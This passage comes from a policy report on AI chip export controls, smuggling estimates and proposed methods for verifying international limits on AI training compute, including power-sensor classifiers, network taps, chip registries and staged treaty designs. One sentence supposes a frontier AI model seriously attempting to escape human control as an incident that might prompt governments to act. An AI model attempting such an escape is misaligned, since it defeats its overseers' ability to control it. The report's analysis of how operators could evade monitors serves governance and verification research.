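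In July 2026, BIS (2026) rewarded the Emirates with a final rule that moved the country into a more favoured group, which makes more licence exceptions available to exporters. Four months later, the positions of Malaysia and Singapore worsened. Washington can thus offer better access in return for cooperation and punish the lack of it, but the published rules set no standard for moving between the groups.

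### How many chips reach forbidden users?

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) give the best-known estimate, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median would fill seven clusters like the one in the example, and the low end would fill half of one.

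The estimate relies heavily on press reports and other public evidence of individual deals, which the study extrapolates to unreported deals, so the range is wide. It suggests that smuggling is probably large enough to matter for frontier training, but it can't show whether enforcement is improving. Even if smuggling halved from one year to the next, the change would fall within the range.

The study also counts only chips that entered China unlawfully. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, a practice that was lawful in 2024, and chips that their foreign subsidiaries bought during the confusion of 2025 and 2026. NTD could find no figure for the subsidiaries' purchases. There seems to be no good public estimate for rented chips either, even though the November rule mainly targets them.

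Lawful sales may supply China with more chips than smuggling does. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval for sales to China of chips like Nvidia's H200, subject to a cap and customer checks. According to CNAS (2026), the cap for each type of chip is half the number already bought for use in the United States, and Nvidia had sold an estimated two million H200s in total. If 85% of those went to American buyers, the cap would be 850,000 chips, six times the median estimate for smuggling in 2024. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100. Actual sales may fall below the cap, since China may not let its companies buy that many. A chip count alone is still poor evidence of a violation, because an inspector who found 20,000 H200s in China would need the licence records to tell whether they were there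 lawfully.

The Institute for Security and Technology found the H200 policy ambiguous and hard to enforce. The same type of chip may now be legal for one Chinese customer and illegal for another, so finding one in China no longer proves a violation, and officials have to trace each chip to its user.

### What BIS can check

BIS had a budget of about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and has some 500 to 600 employees, who handle goods from machine tools to aircraft parts as well as AI chips. Grunewald and Fist found that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which includes four of the five countries that now need licences. The November rule adds licence applications, monthly reports and decisions about tenants to the bureau's work. BIS had help writing the rule, which its press release describes as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the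 National Security Council.

The main tool for checking a buyer abroad is the end-use check. An American official visits the company, either before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive, to see whether the business is real and the goods are where they should be. In recent years BIS has done somewhat more than a thousand of these checks a year, covering all kinds of goods. A visit can confirm that 20,000 chips are in the building, but not who is using them unless the operator also opens its customer records. Officials have to return to confirm that the chips are still there a year later.

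These visits need the host government's permission. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company it planned to check on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. The policy produced some cooperation even from China, which let BIS complete checks on 25 listed companies in 2022. This is one of the few cases in which export controls have directly obtained access for foreign inspectors, though the inspectors were American and visited particular buyers rather than covering a whole country.

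Prosecutions are firmer evidence than estimates, but they cover only the cases that investigators found. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. The authorities had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 4% of the median estimate for 2024.

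In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. If the prosecutors are right, this group handled about 15 times as much equipment, by value, as the defendants in the Texas case, which suggests that a few large channels may account for much of the trade. A small agency could police a few large channels more easily than thousands of small smugglers, provided it could identify the large buyers early.

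Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is the largest open case. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that the company made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The deals are worth more than 60 times BIS's 2025 budget. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, they would cover 300,000 chips. Megaspeed has been building a large data centre at Kota Tinggi in Malaysia, so many of the chips may be where they are supposed to be, and the total is not an estimate of how many were diverted.

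Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive days before BIS issued the November rule, after reports about his ties to a business associate at Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Megaspeed scandal. In mid-November, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said her government was still investigating.

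The Megaspeed case also shows what each government would have to contribute to an investigation. Nvidia's sales records can show how many chips Megaspeed bought, and a visit to Kota Tinggi could show how many it installed. If it installed fewer than it bought, investigators would have to look for the rest in resale and customs records, which several governments hold. If the numbers matched, investigators would still need to find out who had rented the chips. Before November 2026, renting them to a Chinese company was not in itself a breach.

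### Checking where a chip is

A location check could replace some of these visits. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne (2024) propose timing a message between a server and the chip. A trusted server in a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

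Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. The chip's greatest possible distance is therefore:

distance ≤ 300 km per millisecond × delay ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and a chip in Johor responds in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. A response from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres away, would take at least 12.7 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Hainan or anywhere farther north in China. In practice the margin is larger, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables don't run in straight lines.

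A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one, because the chip might be in China or the network in Johor might be busy. The check can confirm that a chip is in a permitted area but can't prove that it is in a forbidden one. Repeated tests from several servers reduce false alarms, and an officer could then visit the few sites that still failed, which would be a better use of time than choosing buildings from a list. The method requires trusted servers reasonably close to the data centres, and it is only as reliable as the protection of the key inside the chip.

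Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had already built software that can show which country its chips are in. Customers could choose whether to install it, which limits its value for enforcement because smugglers presumably wouldn't. China has objected to tracking features in American chips. A compulsory location check would also have to cover the millions of chips already in use, some of which may need a software update, and clusters that owners keep disconnected from the internet for security.

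Members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

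The two bills address different gaps. A location check would help against smuggling but not against the remote use that the November rule targets, because a chip in Johor passes the check whether the customer renting it is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. To address remote use, BIS still needs the operator's customer records. Neither bill would give another government access to what BIS learned.

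## What would international verification check, and what can it check now?

International verification starts with a declaration. Suppose Malaysia and the developer's home country sign an agreement limiting every training run to 10^26 FLOP. Malaysia declares the 20,000-chip cluster, the developer's government declares the 100-day run, and inspectors from an international agency or another member state check both declarations. Inspectors could already count the chips, but they could not yet prove to a distrustful government what the chips had computed. Experiments in 2026 have brought such proof closer.

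Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any set of chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. Inspectors would then have three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared facilities. They think inspectors could always switch off monitored chips as a fallback, and that the supply chain is concentrated enough for inspectors to track new ones. They expect the search for undeclared facilities to fail first, as dangerous models come to need less compute. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether a government would allow any of this.

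### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

The operator of a declared site would give inspectors a list of its chips by serial number, a plan of the racks and a record of the jobs it ran. To check the list, inspectors pick serial numbers at random and look for those chips in the racks. If 1,000 of the 20,000 chips are missing, each pick has a 5% chance of landing on a missing one, so the chance that n picks reveal the gap is:

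1 − 0.95^n

If about 5% of a cluster's chips are missing, inspectors who check 60 at random from the declared inventory have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 200 chips are missing, or about 1% of the cluster, they need to check about 300 for the same chance, which is still a small part of the cluster.

Inspectors need to confirm that the chips are real. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working copies, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper recommends that inspectors check the staff's credentials against a list sent in advance, look for tampered stickers and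 make sure that the equipment runs. A cryptographic signature from a powered-on chip would be stronger evidence than a sticker.

A video inspection is cheaper than an on-site visit. An employee carries a camera through the building and follows the inspector's instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. Unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated feed. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective and visits as highly effective.

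A confirmed chip count sets an upper limit on the site's training compute. To learn how the operator used the chips, inspectors need other evidence, such as the electric current the chips draw. Training software updates the model's weights at the end of each step, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a sensor on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. With their own sensor, inspectors don't have to rely on readings from the chip's software, which an operator can falsify.

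Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways. They trained the classifier on some disguises and tested it on another. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, which trains a small add-on to a model. A second test, which looks for each update of the weights, raised that to at least 98%.

A classifier like this depends on the inspector roughly guessing how an operator might cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids this guesswork by recording only the operator's declared work and flagging anything that looks different. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips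 would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, too many for inspectors to follow up individually. A real training run should still stand out, because it would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at the same time.

The monitor's weak point is the recording of declared work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings that set the monitor's alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in a test where training and inference shared the chip. It still reacted to training that ran openly, so inspectors would struggle to notice the fault and would have to control what the chip does while they record. Kimpson's model also had only 168 million parameters, and the experiment did not include an operator who adapts the disguise to the monitor.

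Inspectors can also watch the data links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters it. The inspector receives the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the messages. Later the inspector picks fingerprints at random, and the operator must supply the matching messages to a secure facility. The facility tests them and gives the inspector only the result.

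Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only fingerprints leave. The gateway also rewrites the free fields in each message's header and changes the message's timing, because an operator could hide information in either.

Checking the data that leaves a data centre can catch the results of a secret training run, but not the run itself. A model with 600 billion parameters takes up 1.2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive, so guards would also have to check what people carry out. Taps on the links between chips could observe the training directly. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, says that both kinds of tap can be added to an existing data centre. The gateway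 is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Rerunning declared work

Fingerprints show that the operator has not changed its records since it made them. To check whether the records were true, inspectors can rerun part of the training. During training, the operator saves the model's weights at regular intervals and notes which data it used between saves. Inspectors choose an interval at random, load the weights from its start, repeat the training on a computer they trust and compare the result with the next saved weights.

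The number of checks inspectors need depends on how small a share of false records they want to detect, not on the size of the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if an operator has falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

Comparing the results is hard because chips round numbers differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a calculation that gives 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. These differences add up over a long run, so a rerun may not match even if the operator was honest. If inspectors accept near matches, the operator can more easily hide work, for example by adding undeclared requests to a batch of declared ones.

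For inference, this problem may be close to solved. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced the output of common inference software bit for bit, given the right records of how the software ran. The method emulates several Nvidia chips in software, so inspectors do not need the same chips as the operator. It would help most under an agreement that allowed a data centre to serve models but not train them, because inspectors could then insist on an exact match.

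Reruns can expose false records, but they cannot detect work that the operator never recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for unrecorded work by comparing the total compute in the declared jobs with an estimate from power sensors. The estimate has to be very accurate. If inspectors cannot tell whether the example cluster did useful work at 40% or 45% of its peak speed over the 100 days, they are unsure about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly enough for a secret run at the EU's threshold. The paper lists the modelling behind such estimates as an open research problem.

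### Asking the chip

The most direct evidence would come from the chip itself. A manufacturer can fuse a secret key into a chip. The chip checks at start-up that its basic software is genuine, and can later use the key to sign a statement of which program it is running. An inspector could verify the signature remotely and check that both sides had approved the program. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, called confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from the cloud provider.

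Ansari reports that current versions do not support jobs spread over several chips, so they cannot attest to a frontier training run. They are also not designed to resist physical attacks, which chip makers leave out of their commercial threat models, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). A state that wants to cheat has the chips in its own buildings and can open them. A well-resourced attacker could extract the key and use it to sign false statements, a risk that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* raises for chips that report their location. Ansari doubts that even a state could do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture the more serious threat, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

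### What works without trusting the other side's chips?

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six ways to verify an agreement: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, so verification could still work if one or two failed. China may suspect that Nvidia chips contain hidden functions, and the United States may suspect the same of Huawei chips. In such cases, Baker and colleagues favour taps and sensors, which inspectors can add to existing hardware. But the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and the sensors would need a separate trusted cluster to analyse the data.

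In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also favour equipment outside the chip. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. A network device can be much simpler, and the two sides could make it together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think that designing, building and installing such devices might take as little as several months of focused work.

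The plan also needs a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together. The operator would send its encrypted data there. The centre would confirm that the data matched the earlier fingerprints, then run each side's tests without revealing either side's secrets to the other. The parties could also rerun declared work there, since neither would accept the other's computer for that.

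The two reports disagree most about what is usable now. Harack and colleagues consider the confidential computing in today's chips one of two workable routes, provided inspectors check all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Baker and colleagues warn that operators could probably circumvent both the on-chip and the external methods until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblowers and interviews the most readily available option, though how well these work is unclear. Harack and colleagues think methods based on people are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

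The security gaps in current chips support Baker and colleagues' caution, because a machine's signature saves inspectors little work if they have to guard every machine to make it believable. Although Harack and colleagues estimate several months for a device, they judge that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool chips in a joint project, because all the members would see how the project used the chips.

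### Bringing new chips under monitoring

Factories would declare each new AI chip in a chip registry. The companies that package the chip, build it into a server, ship it and install it would then each confirm that they had received it. Inspectors at the factory would check the first entry and inspectors at the data centre the last. The registry has to balance:

chips made = installed + in storage or transit + retired + missing

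Suppose the registry shows 23,000 chips sent to the Malaysian operator. Inspectors find 20,000 in the racks and 500 in storage, and the operator says the other 2,500 failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 would lose about 90 chips a year, so the operator would need to explain why so many more had failed.

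Avellar and Grunewald propose to test the registry by recalling chips at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send each selected chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where officials would check it and send it back. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. An international agency could do the same with its own offices. Unlike the location checks proposed for export controls, a recall does not depend on the security of the chip's key. Officials would still have to recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

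Koopmanschap and Barten believe a registry could work while the supply chain stays as concentrated as it is today. As a last resort, governments could halt production at any factory inspectors could not track. Frontier chip factories are so large and complex that building one in secret seems infeasible for now.

The larger difficulty is political, because counting the chips made by Huawei's Chinese suppliers would require China to admit inspectors to its factories or other states to accept China's figures. A registry based on American export records would show where Nvidia's chips went, but not what those suppliers made. Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, but it would matter more if an agreement restricted everyone else's supply. Chips could also disappear in transit before the first data centre registers them. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips from their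 analysis, although Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

### Finding undeclared facilities

To find undeclared data centres, inspectors would have to rely on evidence that the owners failed to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how much is visible. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. But the facilities it had identified house only 15% of all the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Inspectors with access to sales records and building permits should be able to locate more.

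Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for 50 clusters like the one in Malaysia, though nothing suggests anyone has gathered them in one place.

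Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, but its building covers about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because one with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled units like those on hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

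Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts and that detection drops sharply below that size. The 10-megawatt figure is based on one small open study that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. His data-centre classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may well do better than a single open project.

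Whether that detection limit is good enough depends on what an agreement prohibits. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s need about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. If an agreement caps training at that amount, satellites have a reasonable chance of finding a single site that could break the cap within a year. If the cap is 10^25, a site with 1,000 H100s could break it in the same time, and its cooling equipment would look ordinary. Several small sites working together would be similarly hard to detect under the higher cap. In the eight-country example, each provider's 2,500 chips would draw about 3 megawatts, slightly less than the capacity of the largest site that the classifier missed.

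Detection also produces false leads. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Infrared images help a little, because a data centre in use tends to stay at a steady temperature all day. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could work through a list of that length, but the same source puts the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

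Electricity records could narrow the search for hidden data centres, since data centres use nearly constant power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 large ones. Utilities would also have to hand over their records, which a government hiding a data centre would presumably prevent.

All these limits apply to buildings that the owner is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though those near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A secret site might be underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider both more likely than a site on the seabed. Whistleblowers and spies matter most for finding secret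 sites, because a large one needs construction workers, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. A small site is harder to find because it employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces.

A good registry would make the search easier over time. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would only have to find hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. That stock would age and shrink, but better algorithms would let its owner do more with it each year.

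### How ready are the methods?

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have production systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that require R&D have no working prototype, and speculative ones are only concepts. Some mechanisms appear in more than one row because an easy version is further along than a secure one. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the literature.

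| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud providers' records; workload classification for cooperative customers; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data | On-site inspection | Refusal of cloud service; export controls; licensing based on company reports |
| Near-term | Workload classification that resists evasion; know-your-customer rules; location checks by software; chip registry | Remote attestation with commercial secure processors | External limits on networking; controls on the chip supply chain |
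| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip | Attestation of AI workloads by secure processors; proof of training; a separate "guarantee processor" beside the chip; remote attestation that resists state attackers | Off-switches in chips; remote disablement; licences that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | None | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Networking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disablement |

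Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. He names on-chip counting, proof of training and enforcement built into the hardware. On-site inspection is the exception because it suits a treaty and is ready now. MIRI likewise says governments could start inspections almost immediately.

How much this matters depends on the treaty. A ban on large training runs that still allowed inference on the same chips would require the immature methods, because inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. A cap on the number of chips at each site would mainly require counting them. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to switch it off and check that it stays off. This is technically simple, but the operator would lose the use of a very expensive cluster.

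Research since April has filled some of the gaps Ansari identified. He wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion or published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Rahman and Tajdari and Gargiulo and Kulp have now tested their classifiers against evasion, and Kimpson has measured false alarms. Their results support Ansari's "near-term" rating for classification that resists evasion, though monitoring a single chip falls far short of monitoring a cluster. Exact reruns of inference are an advance, but proof of training still belongs under R&D. None of these experiments involved counting operations on the chip.

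Two pilot projects have moved from single chips to racks of servers. Amodo, the hardware engineering company that hosted Kimpson's H200, is building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded red team tries to defeat the verification methods. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. These descriptions come from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which reports no results yet from either project. It also says that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

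## In what order do the published designs build the layers?

Most published designs start with national rules, which a government can pass on its own, and end with treaty inspections. They differ on when access to chips should depend on accepting oversight, and on whether China joins at the start, near the end or not at all. Most also give little detail on what has to happen before governments move from one step to the next.

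### National rules first

Ansari would build the layers in sequence, starting with domestic regulation because cloud providers' records and know-your-customer checks need little new technology. Export controls and chip tracking follow, and treaty verification comes last, in six to eight years or more. He describes each layer as a foundation for the next but doesn't say how to tell when a layer is complete. The EU makes developers of the largest models notify the Commission and the United States has no equivalent, so it is unclear whether his first layer exists yet.

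Ansari also advises governments to prepare international frameworks in parallel. This is consistent with the sequence if the sequence governs only when duties take effect. States could agree now on a format for chip registries, common know-your-customer rules and security specifications for chips, years before an inspector uses any of them. But he warns against passing laws that depend on hardware nobody has built, because unenforceable rules damage the regulator's credibility.

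Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes three parallel tracks that join at the end. On the national track, companies first notify their government of a frontier training run. Later they submit a risk assessment and may have to wait for approval, while data centres report first their size, then how they use their chips, and eventually admit inspectors. On the international track, the government institutes that test AI models agree on shared methods, and summits turn these into standards. An International AI Agency then compares companies' published promises with their conduct before it tries inspecting a data centre.

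The third track would tighten export controls. Each advanced chip would get a unique identity, and its makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give each company a reason to check its buyer. Later generations of chips would carry security features such as location checks.

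The tracks join when the supplier states stop selling large quantities of advanced chips to any state that doesn't meet the agency's standards. A state that later complies can buy again. In the running example, Malaysia would need rules that satisfied the agency before it could receive the 20,000 chips. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date quickly, so a state can't stockpile them and then ignore the agency for long.

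He expects governments to take each national step as AI systems become more capable and riskier, but he doesn't say what level of risk should trigger any of them. The plan started from the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, so when the order was revoked, the United States fell back behind the first phase of the national track.

Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to the export controls and fears of espionage. In a separate plan, the United States and its allies build frontier AI together, their joint project becomes the main site for arms-control checks, and agreements with adversaries come last. This order gives Malaysia a strong reason to regulate early, but it postpones the checks that the United States and China would most want to make on each other.

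*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest condition for moving a country forward, which is passing an audit. Once the leading AI states have regulators, they help other countries set up their own, and a group of like-minded states founds an International AI Organization, which certifies countries instead of companies. To pass the audit, a country must put the organisation's standards into law and show that it can enforce them.

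The standards might require licences for training runs above 10^24 FLOP and for data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips. The two thresholds correspond, since 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days. A licensed data centre would account for every chip it bought and turn away unlicensed developers. All eight providers in the split-run example would need a licence, because each hosts 2,500 chips.

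Certified states could enforce certification through trade, by refusing to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries and refusing to export chips to them. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can ban their airlines from operating in the United States. Software is harder to stop than a plane, though, and a customs officer can't see where a company trained the model behind an online service.

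In the weaker version of the plan, each state decides whether to adopt these restrictions. In the stronger version, once a transition period ends, a state must have written them into its own law to be eligible for certification. Enforcement would then continue unless governments acted to stop it, whereas under most international agreements someone has to act to start it. Trager and colleagues accept that the stronger version would be harder to launch. If a large market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could shrink to the weaker version or collapse.

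Small states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. For instance, Malaysia could have it check the 20,000-chip cluster but keep the power to impose penalties itself. But the design covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude a training run under a defence ministry's direct authority.

### Secure hardware first

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts with a device, a tamper-proof enclosure that would hold each AI chip and a second, simpler processor that can read everything entering and leaving the chip. The second processor could sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10^26 FLOP" without revealing anything else about the model. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. Early versions might use a modified network card for a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras.

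Companies would first buy such hardware to protect their models from theft. The US government would then require it in some foreign data centres as a condition of supplying them with chips. Later, major governments would decide they needed to check each other's training runs, and would start with the hardware already in place. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an incident, such as a serious attempt by a frontier model to escape human control, might persuade them. The timing of this last step therefore can't be planned.

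The export-control step relied on the AI Diffusion Rule. From 2026, the rule would have required approved data centres in middle-tier countries to protect the weights of export-controlled models. Petrie and colleagues proposed requiring these data centres to use secure hardware as well. BIS never enforced the rule and has since removed it.

That duty is therefore gone, but BIS can still create one by attaching conditions to individual licences, as it did for G42 and Humain. However, qualifying American companies don't need a licence for Malaysia, which leaves a large gap because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Congress could also require location checks, one of the functions, through the Chip Security Act.

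Even if BIS had enforced the rule, most of the secure hardware would have been outside the countries that treaty inspectors would need to check first. An American company with the broadest approval had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI compute in the United States and close allies, so a requirement for middle-tier countries would have covered at most a quarter of its chips. Inspectors verifying an agreement between the United States and China would have to start with the other three-quarters and with China's own chips.

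Petrie and colleagues admit that other governments would not fully trust the first devices, because nobody outside the supplier states would have watched the factories make them. They propose using these devices temporarily while those governments' experts study the designs and take samples apart. An international body would then oversee a new design that all parties could accept.

They also estimate when states would stay in such an agreement, using a simple game-theory model. A rough version of the sum gives the existing balance of power a value of 1 and gives both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Suppose a state that breaks the agreement has a 75% chance of winning the race, the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and victory is worth 1.5. The state can expect:

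0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

That is about what it gets by staying in the agreement. If inspectors detect a breach more quickly, the cheater's chance of winning falls and staying in becomes the better choice. So the agreement depends on both whether verification works and how fast. The result is sensitive to the value of victory, which governments may disagree about and have no reason to reveal.

### An agreement between rivals first

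*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead from the beginning, as the first members of an executive council. Other states would join the agreement, which aims to stop anyone from building AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so.

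The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The 20,000-chip cluster would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about 35 hours. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be moved to a monitored facility, or its own site would have to become one. The agreement would also restrict research on better training algorithms.

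Belfield expects the supplier states to use export controls against China, among others, whereas in Scher and colleagues' design China helps apply them to states that stay outside the agreement. That design adds sanctions as a further step and limited military action as a last resort.

They concede that the political will for this agreement doesn't exist, so they also describe stages leading up to it. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres, and notify each other of large training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how operators use their chips. The agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. This design is also gradual, but the rivals exchange information early,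 before either has to accept a limit. The move from one stage to the next depends on political will, and the design has no measure of how much is enough.

Once the agreement is in force, its timetable is much more exact. Governments would register the largest clusters first, by deadlines that roughly match how long each size of cluster would need to break the ban at full speed:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
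|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The first deadlines are realistic only if governments already know where the large clusters are, so Scher and colleagues expect national authorities to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement begins. The later deadlines leave a gap, because an owner who linked ten clusters of 100 H100-equivalents each could reach the banned level of training compute in 12 days, long before any of the clusters had to be registered.

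*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also aims for a worldwide limit, which it calls a "Compute Pause Button". It would first set the rules, then enforce them, verify compliance and use the results to revise the rules. The paper compares this to tax, where a legislature defines taxable income, employers withhold tax from wages and auditors later check the accounts.

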